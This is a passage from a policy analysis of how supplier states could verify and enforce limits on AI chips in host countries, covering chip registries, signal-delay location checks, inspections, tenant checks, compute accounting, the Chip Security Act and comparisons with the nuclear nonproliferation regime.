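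The US government has no American operator to contact about Humain's chips. It can refuse to allow new chips and repairs, but it approved up to 35,000 GB300s. Even if they were no faster than H100s, that many could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 5 to 16 weeks. At the failure rate in Meta's figures, less than 3 percent of them would have failed by then.

American courts would be even slower. Prosecutors indicted Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, in October 2019 for helping Iran evade sanctions, and five years later judges were still ruling on whether it had immunity. Wider sanctions could hurt Saudi Arabia much sooner, but they would also endanger the nearly $1 trillion it has promised to invest in the United States.

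A treaty would have the same problem. In the certification system Trager and colleagues propose, a national regulator would license data centres, so a Saudi official would have to discipline a company chaired by the crown prince. International inspectors could check on the regulator, but they would need the government's consent to enter Saudi sites. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members could respond by cutting off chip supply, and the same 5 to 16 weeks would apply.

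A supplier therefore has to use its power before delivery. It can ship chips in small batches, insist on a foreign operator, or require technical checks that work without the host's help. Washington's condition that G42 become American is an attempt to make the Riyadh case more like the Bangkok one. Commercial deals can have a similar effect. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the packages American vendors sell to governments wanting more control often only change the form of those governments' dependence. A ministry that buys one may own the building and the chips but still rely on an American company's software.

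State operators are common enough to matter. Nearly all the supercomputer projects in Richardson and colleagues' data were public or public-private, and domestic operators accounted for 19 percent of AI investment, although many of them were private companies. Some state operators will not use American chips at all. Brazil's Serpro is negotiating for Huawei equipment. If it runs a large cluster on that equipment, the US government will control neither the operator nor the supplier, and only the Chinese government will be able to withhold further deliveries.

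## Can chips and their use be checked in host states?

If Humain started a forbidden training run in Riyadh, a foreign government would need to know that the chips were there, who was using them, and that they were being used for large-scale training and not to run a chatbot, before it could stop the run. Inspectors and engineers have separate methods for checking each of these, and the methods become less reliable in that order. The United States can enforce most of its rule on Chinese customers if it knows where the chips are and who rents them, but enforcing a treaty that limits training also requires knowing what the chips compute.

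### Registries and serial numbers

The simplest method is bookkeeping. A chipmaker records the serial number, buyer and delivery address of each chip it sells, and the buyer reports any move or resale. An auditor then visits the site, picks serial numbers from the list at random and asks to see those chips. Anyone can copy a serial number label, but Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 also store a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to sign a digital statement of its identity.

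The auditor needs surprisingly few samples. If a share *m* of the chips is missing, a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip with probability:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 1 percent of chips are missing, checking a random sample of about 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press findings that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company accused of passing chips to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. With 37 percent unaccounted for, an auditor would have needed to check only seven serial numbers for a 96 percent chance of finding one missing. The missing chips may have been in storage or in transit, but the auditor would have known to ask where they were.

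Chipmakers keep sales records, and governments compare them with stock in individual cases. There is no shared international register, but the draft superintelligence agreement and the Compute Pause Button would each create one.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The time a signal takes to reach a chip and return can narrow down the chip's location without a visit, because no signal travels faster than light. The verifier sets up a trusted server, called a landmark, in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and returns the signed number, and the landmark checks the signature and how long the reply took. Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance.

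Light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer after 4 milliseconds. The signal had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way:

2 ms × 200 km per ms = 400 km

The chip is therefore within 400 kilometres of Singapore. It could be in Johor, Kuala Lumpur or the Indonesian island of Sumatra, but not in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply from Hainan over fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds.

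Congestion, winding cable routes and slow signing can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time allowed adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the circle where the chip could be. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from Singapore, would miss a 4-millisecond limit if its cable ran a third longer than the straight line, so a sensible verifier would allow more time. A 10-millisecond limit gives a radius of 1,000 kilometres, only halfway from Singapore to Hainan. Signals travel faster by radio, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would extend the radius to 1,500 kilometres, still short of Hainan.

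Checking a chip's location is harder in other host states. Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city, is only about 250 kilometres from Chinese territory, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark server within about 2.5 milliseconds to prove that it had not crossed the border. A treaty body with a separate register for each country would also want more than one landmark. If a server in Kuala Lumpur got an answer within 1 millisecond, the chip would be within 100 kilometres of the city, and no other country has land that close.

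The main weakness is the private key. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, and they think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments rely on the method. A missing response is also ambiguous, because the owner may have switched the chip off.

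Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have located ordinary internet servers by measuring how long they take to respond. For AI chips, the nearest thing to a commercial product is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that owners can choose to install. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind that could estimate which country a chip was in from its response times. Because installation is optional, such software will mostly locate the chips of honest owners.

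### Satellites, electricity meters and trade statistics

Analysts can identify a big campus in satellite images by its substations and cooling equipment and estimate how much power it could draw, but they cannot tell from the images which chips are inside. An installation at the threshold in the November 2026 rule, roughly one megawatt, would fit in one hall of an ordinary building, and analysts would probably miss it.

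Electricity meters provide better evidence. The 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's count would draw at least 35 MW, which the local grid company would almost certainly notice. But the grid company answers to the host government, and a meter reading doesn't identify the chips or the tenant. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for hidden data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites.

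Trade statistics can reveal diversion after the fact. According to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's figures for another case imply a price of about $17,700 for the processing capacity of one H100 chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy the capacity of about 180,000 H100s. Some of the servers may have held no AI chips, and customs offices often record the same trade differently, so the real number could be much lower.

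### Inspections and the Megaspeed case

In a US end-use check, an officer visits the buyer and compares the goods with the export papers. In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and they had to check controlled goods of every kind, from machine tools to aircraft parts. One officer in Singapore covered much of Southeast Asia.

The host government has to agree to a check, but the US can penalise local buyers if it refuses. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and scrutiny. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List. This gives local companies a reason to lobby their government to allow checks.

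Singapore cooperated in the Megaspeed case. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 American and Singaporean officers carried out a joint end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang.

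The governments have not publicly established what happened to the chips. In February 2026 Singapore's police found insufficient evidence to prosecute Huang, though they issued her a warning and barred her from returning. Malaysia's police have been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025, and Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that the minister declined to say whether the police had found supporting evidence.

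On 23 November 2026, 17 months after the joint check, Commerce announced that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS also listed six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege in the rule that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it obeys export controls. It has hired an American law firm to lead what CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) calls a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs.

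A chipmaker has a conflict of interest when it counts its customers' chips. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's machines, although it had earned billions of dollars from the company. A regime would be wise to have someone other than the seller do the counting.

Host states also bring their own cases. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers, worth about 13 million US dollars, whose re-export would have needed a Malaysian permit (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Singapore charged four companies over servers sent to Malaysia, and its police seized assets worth $56 million (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). When Singapore charged three men over servers in February 2025, its home affairs minister said that the investigation had begun with a tip-off and that Washington had made no request (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media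 Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). Malaysia was under more pressure, as its trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025).

### Estimates of how many chips reach China

Three groups have published estimates of how many chips reach China in breach of US controls. The estimates cover physical chips but not computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

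| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that existing laws make detailed data hard to collect. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected forward from CNAS's figure for 2024.

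Epoch AI, a research institute, combined two estimates. For the first, its researchers added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted each case for doubt, then scaled up the result for undetected cases, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handled and got 700,000.

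Most of the uncertainty in the first calculation comes from the detection rate, a guess that draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. That the three estimates agree is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk and the second half of Epoch AI's work both build on CNAS. Still, at Epoch AI's median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI compute and equal about 40 times the 16,000 H100s of India's Yotta.

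Other evidence suggests that the problem is large. The US government has charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to Evertiq. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) examined six months of government records and concluded that the cases it found almost certainly understate the true volume of smuggling.

### Checking who rents the chips

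A tenant identity check starts when a customer applies for an account. The operator collects company documents, traces the owners up to the ultimate parent and compares the names with sanctions and export lists. It then has to add up the computing power that related customers rent, since the November rule applies only above 12 million TPP. It also has to repeat the check when a customer's ownership changes.

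BIS's due-diligence duty is the only check on users that a supplier state now imposes on data centres in every host state. It covers indirect as well as direct ownership, CyberScoop notes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* supports such checks on the grounds that Washington cannot otherwise know how Chinese companies use rented chips. Banks have decades of experience with similar checks, but data centres have no common standard for how thorough theirs must be.

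Operators also have a conflict of interest, since the customers they investigate pay them. The host state often holds the best records. Singapore, for example, keeps a register of the people who control its companies, which its police can consult but the public cannot. An American cloud company in Johor can ask a tenant who owns it, but only Malaysian or Singaporean officials may be able to check the answer. A host that agreed to confirm ownership on request would help enforcement a great deal without letting foreign inspectors into any building.

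### Checking what the chips compute

Even an accurate count of chips and tenants does not show whether a cluster is training a banned model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and the chips it used. A verifier checks a sample of the log, for instance by rerunning part of a declared job on trusted machines and comparing the results. The verifier then adds up the unverified chip-hours and assesses whether they would be enough to train a banned model.

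The Paraguayan example makes the difficulty clear. In 90 days, 2,000 H100s supply:

2,000 × 24 × 90 = 4.32 million chip-hours

At the pace of DeepSeek's V3 run, reaching the draft superintelligence agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 0.93 million GPU-hours. To rule out a banned run within 90 days, the verifier would have to account for at least 78 percent of the site's GPU-hours. But a developer can pause a run and resume it later, so the verifier may need to cover a longer period, and over a full year the share rises to 95 percent. To rule out an undeclared run at the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, the verifier would have to account for 99.8 percent of the site's GPU-hours over 90 days.

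Running jobs again also requires access to the tenant's code and data, or a data centre that both sides trust to hold them. Scher and Thiergart call finding such a data centre "a tall order". Measuring power use is less intrusive and can help tell training from inference, because the two tend to draw electricity in different patterns, but they doubt it would work against a state that was trying to disguise what it was running.

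They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. An inspector could divide a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups, without having to read any code. Hosts could still sell the use of finished models, since text takes up little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. At DeepSeek's training speed per chip, one group working alone would need about ten months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Limiting connections would not catch dangerous uses of finished models, and it would become less effective as methods for training over slow links improved.

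Engineers have also proposed attaching a sealed processor to each chip, which would check the chip's memory against the declared job and destroy itself if someone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years. Two years later, no commercial data centre is known to use it. Most of the other technical methods were also years from use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart suggested physical access as a substitute. They also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These need no new technology, but they do need courts in the host state that will protect an engineer who reports her employer.

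### Whose consent each method needs

| Method | What it checks | Whose consent | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade statistics | Where chips go, roughly | Neither host nor companies, if the figures are public | In use by researchers |
| Satellite images | Where large sites are | Neither | In use, but cannot count chips |
| Sales registry | Where chips should be | Chipmaker and operator | Company records only |
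| Signal delay | Where chips are | Chipmaker and operator | Optional software, no official requirement |
| Tenant identity checks | Who uses chips | Operator, and the host for private ownership records | Required by the US for Chinese customers, no common standard |
| Grid meter readings | Size and activity of a site | Host, in most countries | Meters exist, no agreed use for verification |
| On-site inspection | Where chips are, sometimes who uses them | Host | In use, with few inspectors |
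| Compute accounting | What chips compute | Operator and tenant, and the host for visits | Research |
| Limits on links between chips | Whether large training is possible | Operator, and the host for visits | Research |

A host state can obstruct some checks that formally need only a company's consent. For instance, it could forbid operators to respond to foreign landmarks, the servers used to verify a chip's location, as the EU forbids its companies to comply with certain American sanctions. But no foreign government can do much to check what the chips compute unless the host allows regular visits, as countries do for nuclear inspectors.

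### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that this could mean site inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself.

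Commerce would choose among the options, and any one would be enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text requires only "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the objection is sound, because the seven-sample audit of Megaspeed works only if the company does not know the date and the serial numbers in advance.

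The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, told Congress in March 2026 that tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives were much more positive in private, but admits they never put this in writing (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Both have a stake in the outcome, since Foster wants the bill to pass and Nvidia would have to pay for the work. Nvidia's own location software suggests that the basic measurement is feasible, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether tracking can resist tampering.

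The Chip Security Act may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the set contains three bills and that Scott's was the last approval leaders needed. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among three under consideration in November, but Congress had not passed the package by 5 December.

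If it does pass this month, the requirement might not start until December 2027. The committee's text covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer, so it appears to exclude chips already installed unless they are moved. The requirement would also have done little about the imagined run in Riyadh, because Humain's chips would report a location Washington had approved.

### Objections about spying and remote shut-off

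Governments that buy American chips may fear that a location check is a way to spy on them or switch off their machines. China has objected most prominently. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors and no hidden "kill switches" for disabling them remotely. Host states have said less about this in public, but a Brazilian government that wants to depend on neither Washington nor Beijing has reason to worry.

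The spying objection is the easier one to answer. A signal-delay check needs a random number, a signature and the chip's identity, none of which reveals a tenant's work. Scher and Thiergart note that the check could disclose only a general location, such as that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. The host's telecoms regulator could run one of the landmarks and publish the software. Hosts should be more careful with general monitoring software, which can also collect data on how hard the chips are working. They could reasonably insist on a separate program that only answers the landmark.

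The usual proposal on remote shut-off is to separate the check from the penalty. A chip that failed to answer a check would keep working, so a hospital in Bangkok would not lose its computing because of a broken cable. The chip's owner would have, say, two weeks to explain before an inspection or a halt to new deliveries. Designs such as the Compute Pause Button can't offer this assurance because their chips enforce limits themselves.

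No technical arrangement completely removes the risk that a supplier could shut off its chips. Nvidia writes the low-level software that runs its chips, and a later update could add a shut-off function. A host could require operators to test updates before installing them, but few ministries have the expertise to find a hidden function. Host governments already accept this risk whenever they buy American chips, with or without a location check. If they bought from Huawei, they would have to trust the Chinese government instead.

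## Did access bargains work in the nuclear regime?

Under the nuclear nonproliferation regime, states accept inspections and limits in return for technology they could not easily make themselves. Most plans for AI chips in host states borrow from this bargain, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is explicitly modelled on it. The nuclear bargain is about seventy years old, long enough to see which states accepted the terms, which held out and how much restraint suppliers got for their help.

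### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers share their technology for peaceful uses, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act the next year to allow it. The United States then helped dozens of countries build research reactors and trained their scientists. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, must both promote nuclear energy and limit its military use.

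The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept theirs, and every other party promised never to acquire one. Three articles set out the exchange:

- Article III: states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and no party may export such material or specialised equipment to them without safeguards.
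- Article IV: every party has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others should do so, with regard for the needs of developing countries.
- Article VI: all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

Only Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is precise enough to check. Inspectors can count uranium, but no agency can rule that a supplier has shared too little technology or that a nuclear-armed state has negotiated disarmament in bad faith. The five recognised nuclear-armed states still hold more than 11,000 warheads, and other parties to the treaty have complained about this for decades.

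The IAEA also gives technical help, mostly training and equipment for purposes such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and reactor safety. The main fund receives a little under €100 million a year in voluntary contributions and supports about 150 countries, or well under €1 million each. Countries do not have to join the NPT to benefit, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never joined, has received this help for decades. In March 2007 the IAEA's board stopped or cut back 22 of Iran's 55 projects after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Aid on this scale is too small to change a government's mind about something it considers vital.

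Suppliers had more to withhold. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, although India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what to sell and to whom. Under its guidelines since 1992, members should sell reactors and fuel only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The group now has 48 members, and its guidelines are not binding, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The guidelines still gave states a practical reason to join the treaty, because a country outside it could buy very little.

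### Lighter terms for small states and stricter inspections

Most countries have almost no nuclear material, so the IAEA offers them a small quantities protocol. To qualify, a state must have no more than about one kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The protocol holds most safeguards procedures "in abeyance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. About a hundred states have had one, including Kenya and Paraguay. This spares small governments much paperwork. A treaty on compute could do the same for a country with a few hundred chips.

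The weakness of the small quantities protocol is that each state declares its own eligibility, and under the original text inspectors had no routine way to check. The IAEA tightened the text in 2005 and asked states to accept the change. Saudi Arabia kept its old protocol until 2024, although an Argentine company had already worked on a research reactor there. The problem would be much worse with chips, because a country can go from a few hundred to 50,000 in a year, as Armenia may be about to do.

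Iraq exposed a bigger gap. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad while Iraq worked on a bomb in other buildings on the same site and elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places with no declared nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and take environmental samples to check for traces of secret work. It also requires states to report more about their research and imports.

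Many governments at first declined to adopt the Additional Protocol. They had already given up nuclear weapons, the protocol added duties without adding benefits, and the nuclear-armed states had not disarmed. At the end of 2003, fewer than 40 states had it in force. The number is now 144, partly because the United States has asked for the protocol in its nuclear deals since George W. Bush's presidency. A regime that leaves an essential verification power out of its original terms may need decades to add it.

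Brazil and Argentina still refuse the Additional Protocol, but since 1991 they have inspected each other through a joint agency, alongside the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil put screens around its centrifuges at Resende to protect their design. After months of argument, the IAEA agreed to check the pipes and connections and leave the machines covered. Data centre inspectors would face a similar conflict over access to a tenant's code.

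### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

The United States will not export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country without a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The UAE signed one in 2009 with unusually strict terms. Under Article 7, it "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory", which rules out enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol.

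Enrichment is sensitive because the same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to 5 percent, the usual reactor grade, takes more than three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. Enriching it to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths.

In return, the UAE could build its nuclear power station at Barakah. South Korea supplied the four reactors, but their design contains American technology, so the UAE also needed Washington's agreement. All four are now running, with a combined capacity of about 5,600 MW. If the UAE started enriching uranium, the United States could end cooperation and demand its materials and equipment back. According to an earlier Arms Control Association article, critics objected that the restriction did not apply to other suppliers, such as France.

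The UAE has kept its side of the bargain for 17 years, which is the best evidence that negotiated access bargains can work. But it gave up little, because it had no enrichment plant to close and most states have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*).

Emirati negotiators also won a clause that lets the UAE ask for talks on changing its agreement if Washington gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal, though nothing changes automatically. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed Tehran limited enrichment. Dawn reported that the American congressman Ed Royce then said the Emirati ambassador had told him the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its commitment not to enrich uranium. The embassy replied that the government had not officially changed its position.

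Saudi Arabia refused the same terms for more than a decade. J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* explains that Riyadh insisted on the full enrichment rights of an NPT member. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would do the same "as soon as possible".

In July 2026 Washington signed an agreement that gave Saudi Arabia much of what it had sought. The two governments will study enrichment for two years. If both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 percent, or to 20 percent after a further study. Saudi Arabia doesn't have to accept the Additional Protocol. Under a separate bilateral agreement, IAEA inspectors can visit sites covered by the American deal at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. The Arms Control Association concludes that inspectors would probably have no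 right to visit undeclared sites, the same gap that Iraq exposed.

The deal is not yet in force. The Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts it will take effect later in December unless Congress blocks it. President Trump says the deal also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the deal's text contains no such condition. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the next Congress could make the deal hard to carry out.

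Defenders note that only two of the 26 American agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the strict standard. They also argue that Russia or China would otherwise get the business, worth tens of billions of dollars. Menton accepts that both would be keen to sell reactors, but notes that neither has shown much interest in selling enrichment technology, the more dangerous product. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, because "they don't even have a nuclear reactor yet." The study may come to nothing, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia could in that case pursue enrichment without American help after ten years.

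The UAE accepted strict terms at once, while its neighbour held out and got looser ones, which weakens the case for complying early. An equal-terms clause compensates the early joiner, but it also means that a concession to one country may spread to the next. Menton adds that the United States has already opened the possibility of enrichment for South Korea.

### India's exemption

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After its 1974 nuclear test, and more so after 1992, suppliers refused it most nuclear trade, and by the mid-2000s its reactors were short of uranium. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner, so Congress changed the law in 2006 to allow nuclear cooperation. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities.

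India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, but not the other eight or its weapons plants. It also agreed to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, and signed a version of the Additional Protocol that critics consider weak.

| | UAE, 2009 | India, 2008 | Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT member | Yes | No, and has nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Gave up both | Kept both | Enrichment possible after a joint study |
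| Inspections | All nuclear material, plus the Additional Protocol | Only facilities that India lists as civilian | All nuclear material, plus extra checks at sites in the American deal |
| Result by December 2026 | Four reactors running | Imported uranium, no American reactors | Not yet in force |

Russia, France, Canada and Kazakhstan have all sold India uranium since then. The Bush administration had argued that the agreement would lead to reactor sales, but no American company has sold India a reactor. Supporters of the exemption can point to reactors that inspectors now visit but previously did not. Critics answer that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for weapons.

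After India's exemption, Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China then agreed to build Pakistan two more reactors at Chashma, arguing that an older contract covered them. India got its exemption because of its size and its value to Washington, which few states hosting AI data centres could match.

### Did peaceful help restrain weapons programmes?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the mid-1970s. Apart from the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, no country has built one while remaining a party to the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

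American security guarantees, the threat of sanctions and lack of interest kept many states from seeking nuclear weapons, so these numbers don't show that access to technology caused the restraint. Political scientists have therefore compared countries that received different amounts of help, and their results weaken the case for copying the bargain.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as military disputes, he found that countries with such agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Training and ordinary reactors also appeared to raise the risk, apparently because they gave a country the scientists and confidence to try building a bomb.

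Fuhrmann counted signed agreements, many of which led to little or no trade. A government that secretly wanted a bomb also had good reason to sign as many as it could, so the wish for weapons may have caused the agreements. Matthew Kroenig, one of several critics who replied to Fuhrmann in print, attributes the danger to a narrower kind of help. His *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states that had received weapon designs, bomb material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

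In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow sorted the IAEA's technical aid projects by subject. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes. Counting these projects is a better measure than counting signatures because the agency actually ran them. The finding doesn't settle whether the aid led states to seek weapons, since a government already planning a bomb would ask for this kind of help.

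Nicholas Miller reached a more favourable conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes increase a country's technical ability, but they also attract foreign attention, which makes secret work easier to detect, and rely on imported fuel and equipment that the country could lose under sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tested whether the NPT itself discouraged states from pursuing weapons or merely attracted those that never wanted a bomb. They estimated how inclined each country was to sign from its record of joining other treaties and, after adjusting for this, still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons.

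All of these studies depend on very few cases. By most counts, fewer than thirty countries have ever started a nuclear weapons programme. Several did so in secret, and scholars disagree about the dates. Reclassifying two or three countries can change a study's result. Mark Bell, in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), found that most of the factors in this literature poorly predict which states sought the bomb.

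The findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Nuclear help made countries more capable, and the most sensitive help was the most dangerous. Continuing dependence on suppliers gave countries more to lose by breaking a promise. A supplier would therefore do best to sell the ordinary product generously and keep the dangerous one at home, as under the UAE agreement. This is harder with chips, because the same hardware runs finished models and trains new ones.

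### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, was modelled on the IAEA and also supports peaceful uses of chemistry. It trains chemists from developing countries, equips laboratories and helps members prepare for chemical attacks.

That aid takes up a small part of the budget and is unlikely to explain why almost every country joined. The convention also bars members from selling certain industrial chemicals to states outside it, which gives companies a reason to want their governments to join. And it treats all members alike, since none may keep chemical weapons. But most armies had little use for these weapons by the 1990s, so giving them up was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up advanced AI would be. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American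 air strikes and went on using chemical weapons.

### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which stress how different the two technologies are. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself instructive. For host states, the differences affect both sides of the bargain.

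Chips need replacing within a few years, so their supplier can renew its conditions with each order. A reactor supplier cannot do this, because reactors last much longer. Those at Barakah should run for 60 years, and their owner can buy fuel from several countries and store it. Cutting off chip supplies would still take effect slowly, because installed chips keep running.

Renting computing power has no close nuclear equivalent. A country that wants enriched uranium has to take delivery of it, and safeguards can track the material. A company in Shenzhen can rent a cluster in Johor and take home a finished model as a file, and a thief could also take the model that way. According to works in Hatz's review, chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a model's weights. A regime that counted only what was on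 each member's territory, as Article III does, would miss foreign companies renting chips there.

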